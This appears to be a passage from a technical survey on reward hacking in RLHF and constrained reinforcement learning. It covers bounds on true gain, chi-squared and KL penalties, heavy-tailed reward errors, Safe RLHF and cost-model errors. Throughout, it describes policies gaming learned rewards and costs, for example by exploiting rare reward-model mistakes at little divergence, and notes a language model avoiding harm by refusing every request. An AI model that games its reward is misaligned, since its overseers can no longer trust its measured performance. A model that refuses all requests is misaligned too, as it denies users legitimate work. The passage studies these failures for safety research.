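Laidlaw and colleagues derive a bound that can also guarantee a gain. They assume only that the measured and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions a base policy visits, so the two may disagree completely about behaviour the base policy never shows. They define reward hacking as optimising the measured reward and ending up with a lower true return than the base policy, which is a failure of baseline safety judged by the true reward.

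Let G̃ be the measured gain over the base policy and G the true gain, each divided by the standard deviation of its reward under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) × [G̃ − √((1−r²)χ²)].

The χ² divergence measures how much more often the new policy visits certain state-action pairs than the base policy does. It is the average of (new frequency/base frequency) − 1 over the new policy's behaviour. The bound applies only if the base policy sometimes visits every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

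Suppose r is 0.8 and the measured gain is 0.4. If χ² is 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If the policy has to move further to get the same measured gain, so that χ² is 1, the bound allows a true loss of up to 0.25.

The bound is hard to use when the correlation is weak. For a given χ², the measured gain can be at most √χ², and it must exceed √(1−r²) times that maximum to guarantee any improvement. The learner therefore needs more than 60 per cent of the largest possible gain at r = 0.8, and more than about 87 per cent at r = 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any r between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. Estimating r also requires measuring the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

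Their theory suggests two changes to the usual KL penalty. One is to use χ², which penalizes unusual behaviour more heavily. If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, each unit of its new probability adds about 7 to the KL penalty and about 1,000 to the χ² penalty. The other is to compare how often the policies visit each state rather than their choices within a state, because a small change in choices can lead to very different states. They prove that penalties on choices alone can't, in general, guarantee a true improvement. For a chatbot that writes a single response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

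These are median true returns from three of the five test problems, over five runs each. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
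| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far below its baseline. In glucose control, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's choices, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Only penalties on visits prevented this. For the language model, the advantage of χ² over KL is smaller than the variation between runs. All the penalised results are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true return, which a developer normally couldn't identify. The "true" reward for the language model was a larger reward model, and the researchers didn't train on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

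### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes an enormous mistake. Suppose the reference model writes a meaningless response once in a million times, and the reward model gives it a score of 10,000. A new policy that writes it once in a thousand times raises the average measured reward by about 10. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.006, and the true quality of the responses hardly changes.

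*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen whenever the measured reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can raise its average score by 1 point by scoring about t with probability 1/t. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the original probability of such a score is 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and when it is e^(−t) (a light tail).

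| Score t | New probability | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

If the reward error has a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain in measured reward with less and less divergence from the reference model by concentrating on rarer and more extreme errors. The measured reward can therefore rise without limit while the divergence approaches zero and the true reward stays at the reference model's level. If the error has a light tail, the divergence needed for a given gain doesn't shrink.

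Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, and true quality has a light tail but no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the errors average zero at every level of quality but vary widely only for mediocre responses. The highest scores could then come from mediocre responses with large positive errors, and selecting for a high score would not improve true quality.

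They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The scores of thousands of random or model-written texts looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model overrated. Using the best one they found in 1 per cent of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The results are reassuring for these two models, but the search could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

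A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out this failure, but a faulty checker can still give 1 to wrong answers. Even with an unbounded reward, training may never find the policies described in the proof. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

### A learned limit on harm

A KL penalty treats harmless and harmful changes to the policy alike. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a separate limit on harm, which makes training a constrained Markov decision process with a learned cost.

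Crowdworkers first label each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then rank the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. A reward model learns the helpfulness ranking. A cost model learns the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels, so that harmful responses get positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

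Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead and use the Lagrangian method to adjust the penalty. As with any limit on an average, safe responses can offset a very harmful one.

Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. According to the crowdworkers, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and the model also became more helpful. This is strong evidence of a real reduction, because people, not the cost model, judged the responses. But from the second round onwards, the researchers also attacked the model and added the successful prompts to its training, so the limit on cost doesn't explain the whole reduction. A comparison with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, is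 a better test of the constraint. None of them gave as good a combination of helpfulness and harmlessness as the adjustable penalty.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee of the Seldonian kind. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains one candidate under a deliberately strict version of the cost limit:

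average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ.

K depends on the accepted failure probability and the amount of data. The method then tests the candidate once on held-out prompts, as High Confidence Policy Improvement does with held-out trajectories. The method returns the candidate only if an upper bound on its average cost is within the limit.

With δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. A method that failed at the 10 per cent rate δ allows would have a 4 per cent chance of passing all 30. GPT-4 also compared responses to 100 prompts from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with HC-RLHF against those from Safe RLHF. It rated the HC-RLHF responses more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, and more helpful in 55 and less helpful in 30.

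The guarantee applies to the learned cost, and the 30 trials used that same cost to decide which models were unsafe. If the cost model gives a dangerous answer a cost of −2, the test counts that answer as safe, and testing on more prompts doesn't correct the error. The proof also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training, so it doesn't cover people who rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

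Several other methods change how the limit works but still depend on learned costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable penalty with a fixed one, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

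*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the cost model that Dai and colleagues released, trained on data from all three rounds. In their tests, a cost model trained this way correctly classified 86 per cent of responses as safe or harmful. Methods that use the same cost model share its mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that any of them is safe.

### When the cost model is wrong

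A cost model can rank and classify every case correctly and still let a learner exceed its cost limit. Suppose four trips have true costs of 0, 10, 20 and 90, and the limit is an average of 20. People can report which of two trips was worse and which trips were above 20, but not by how much. A model with learned costs of 0, 10, 20 and 30 fits all their answers. Its average is 15, which is within the limit, but the true average is 30, which exceeds it.

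Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this is a common problem. One accident often leads to others, so true costs tend to have a long upper tail, while the standard preference model tends to learn a symmetric spread. They tested the effect on simulated robots, where the true cost is known. These are average true costs over five runs, with returns in brackets:

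| Source of the cost | Goal (limit 20) | Push (limit 35) | Button (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 20.7 (23.5) | 36.2 (4.8) | 38.3 (9.0) |
| Standard preference model | 27.0 (24.3) | 41.9 (4.1) | 50.8 (9.0) |
| RLSF | 8.2 (5.8) | 20.1 (1.1) | 4.3 (−2.0) |
| Li and colleagues' model | 18.5 (23.4) | 34.9 (3.2) | 37.5 (8.7) |

With the standard preference model, the learner exceeded its limits by 20 to 35 per cent, even though it had converged to a policy that met the learned limit. RLSF, an earlier method that learns from judgements of short segments, probably errs in the other direction, since it stayed well within the limits but lost most of the return.

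Li and colleagues' model requires unsafe trips to score above the limit by a margin, which stretches the upper tail of the predicted costs. Too small a margin leaves the cost too low, and too large a margin makes the learner overcautious. During training, the method adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe trips matches the share that people label unsafe.

In a preliminary test on a language model with 1 billion parameters, their method won 82.1 per cent of comparisons for harmlessness, while Safe RLHF won 76.5 per cent. An AI model judged these comparisons, and there is no true cost to check its judgements against. This model and those in the HC-RLHF tests are small, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use.

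### Is harm easier to limit than to price?

The main argument for a separate cost is that a limit on harm keeps its meaning when the reward changes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a learner with only a task objective may trade safety for reward. In the first delivery example, a penalty of 20 for toppling kept the robot off the ramp when a parcel was worth 10. If the company raises the value of a parcel to 25, the ramp becomes the better route at any penalty below 22.5, so the robot starts to topple again even though the ramp is no more dangerous. The limit of 0.02 topples per trip would need no change.

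People also seem to find it easier to judge helpfulness and safety separately. Crowdworkers in Dai and colleagues' study agreed with one another 69.0 per cent of the time about helpfulness and 66.5 per cent about safety, but only 61.7 per cent when they had to give one overall preference. The difference is modest, but it suggests that combining the two judgements adds noise before training starts.

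Laidlaw and colleagues reply that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints. The front sensor in the opening example is a badly designed cost, and training for reward favors policies that exploit whatever the sensor misses. A correct cost can also mislead, because a policy can lower it by doing less, like the Safety Gym robot that never learned to walk. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) makes the same point about simulated driving. Similarly, a language model can avoid harmful answers by refusing every request.

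The reply is right that a separate cost doesn't remove the problem, but that is no reason to prefer a single reward. With a single reward, designers still have to measure the harm, and they also have to weight it correctly against the rest of the reward. A separate cost requires only the right measurement and the right limit, and people can check both against examples of behaviour.

Those examples have to come from the current policy, because a learner moves towards behaviour that the original data didn't cover. When Li and colleagues trained their cost model only on data collected in advance, the true cost on the Goal task was 22.7, above the limit of 20. When they also added a few new labels during training, it was 18.5.
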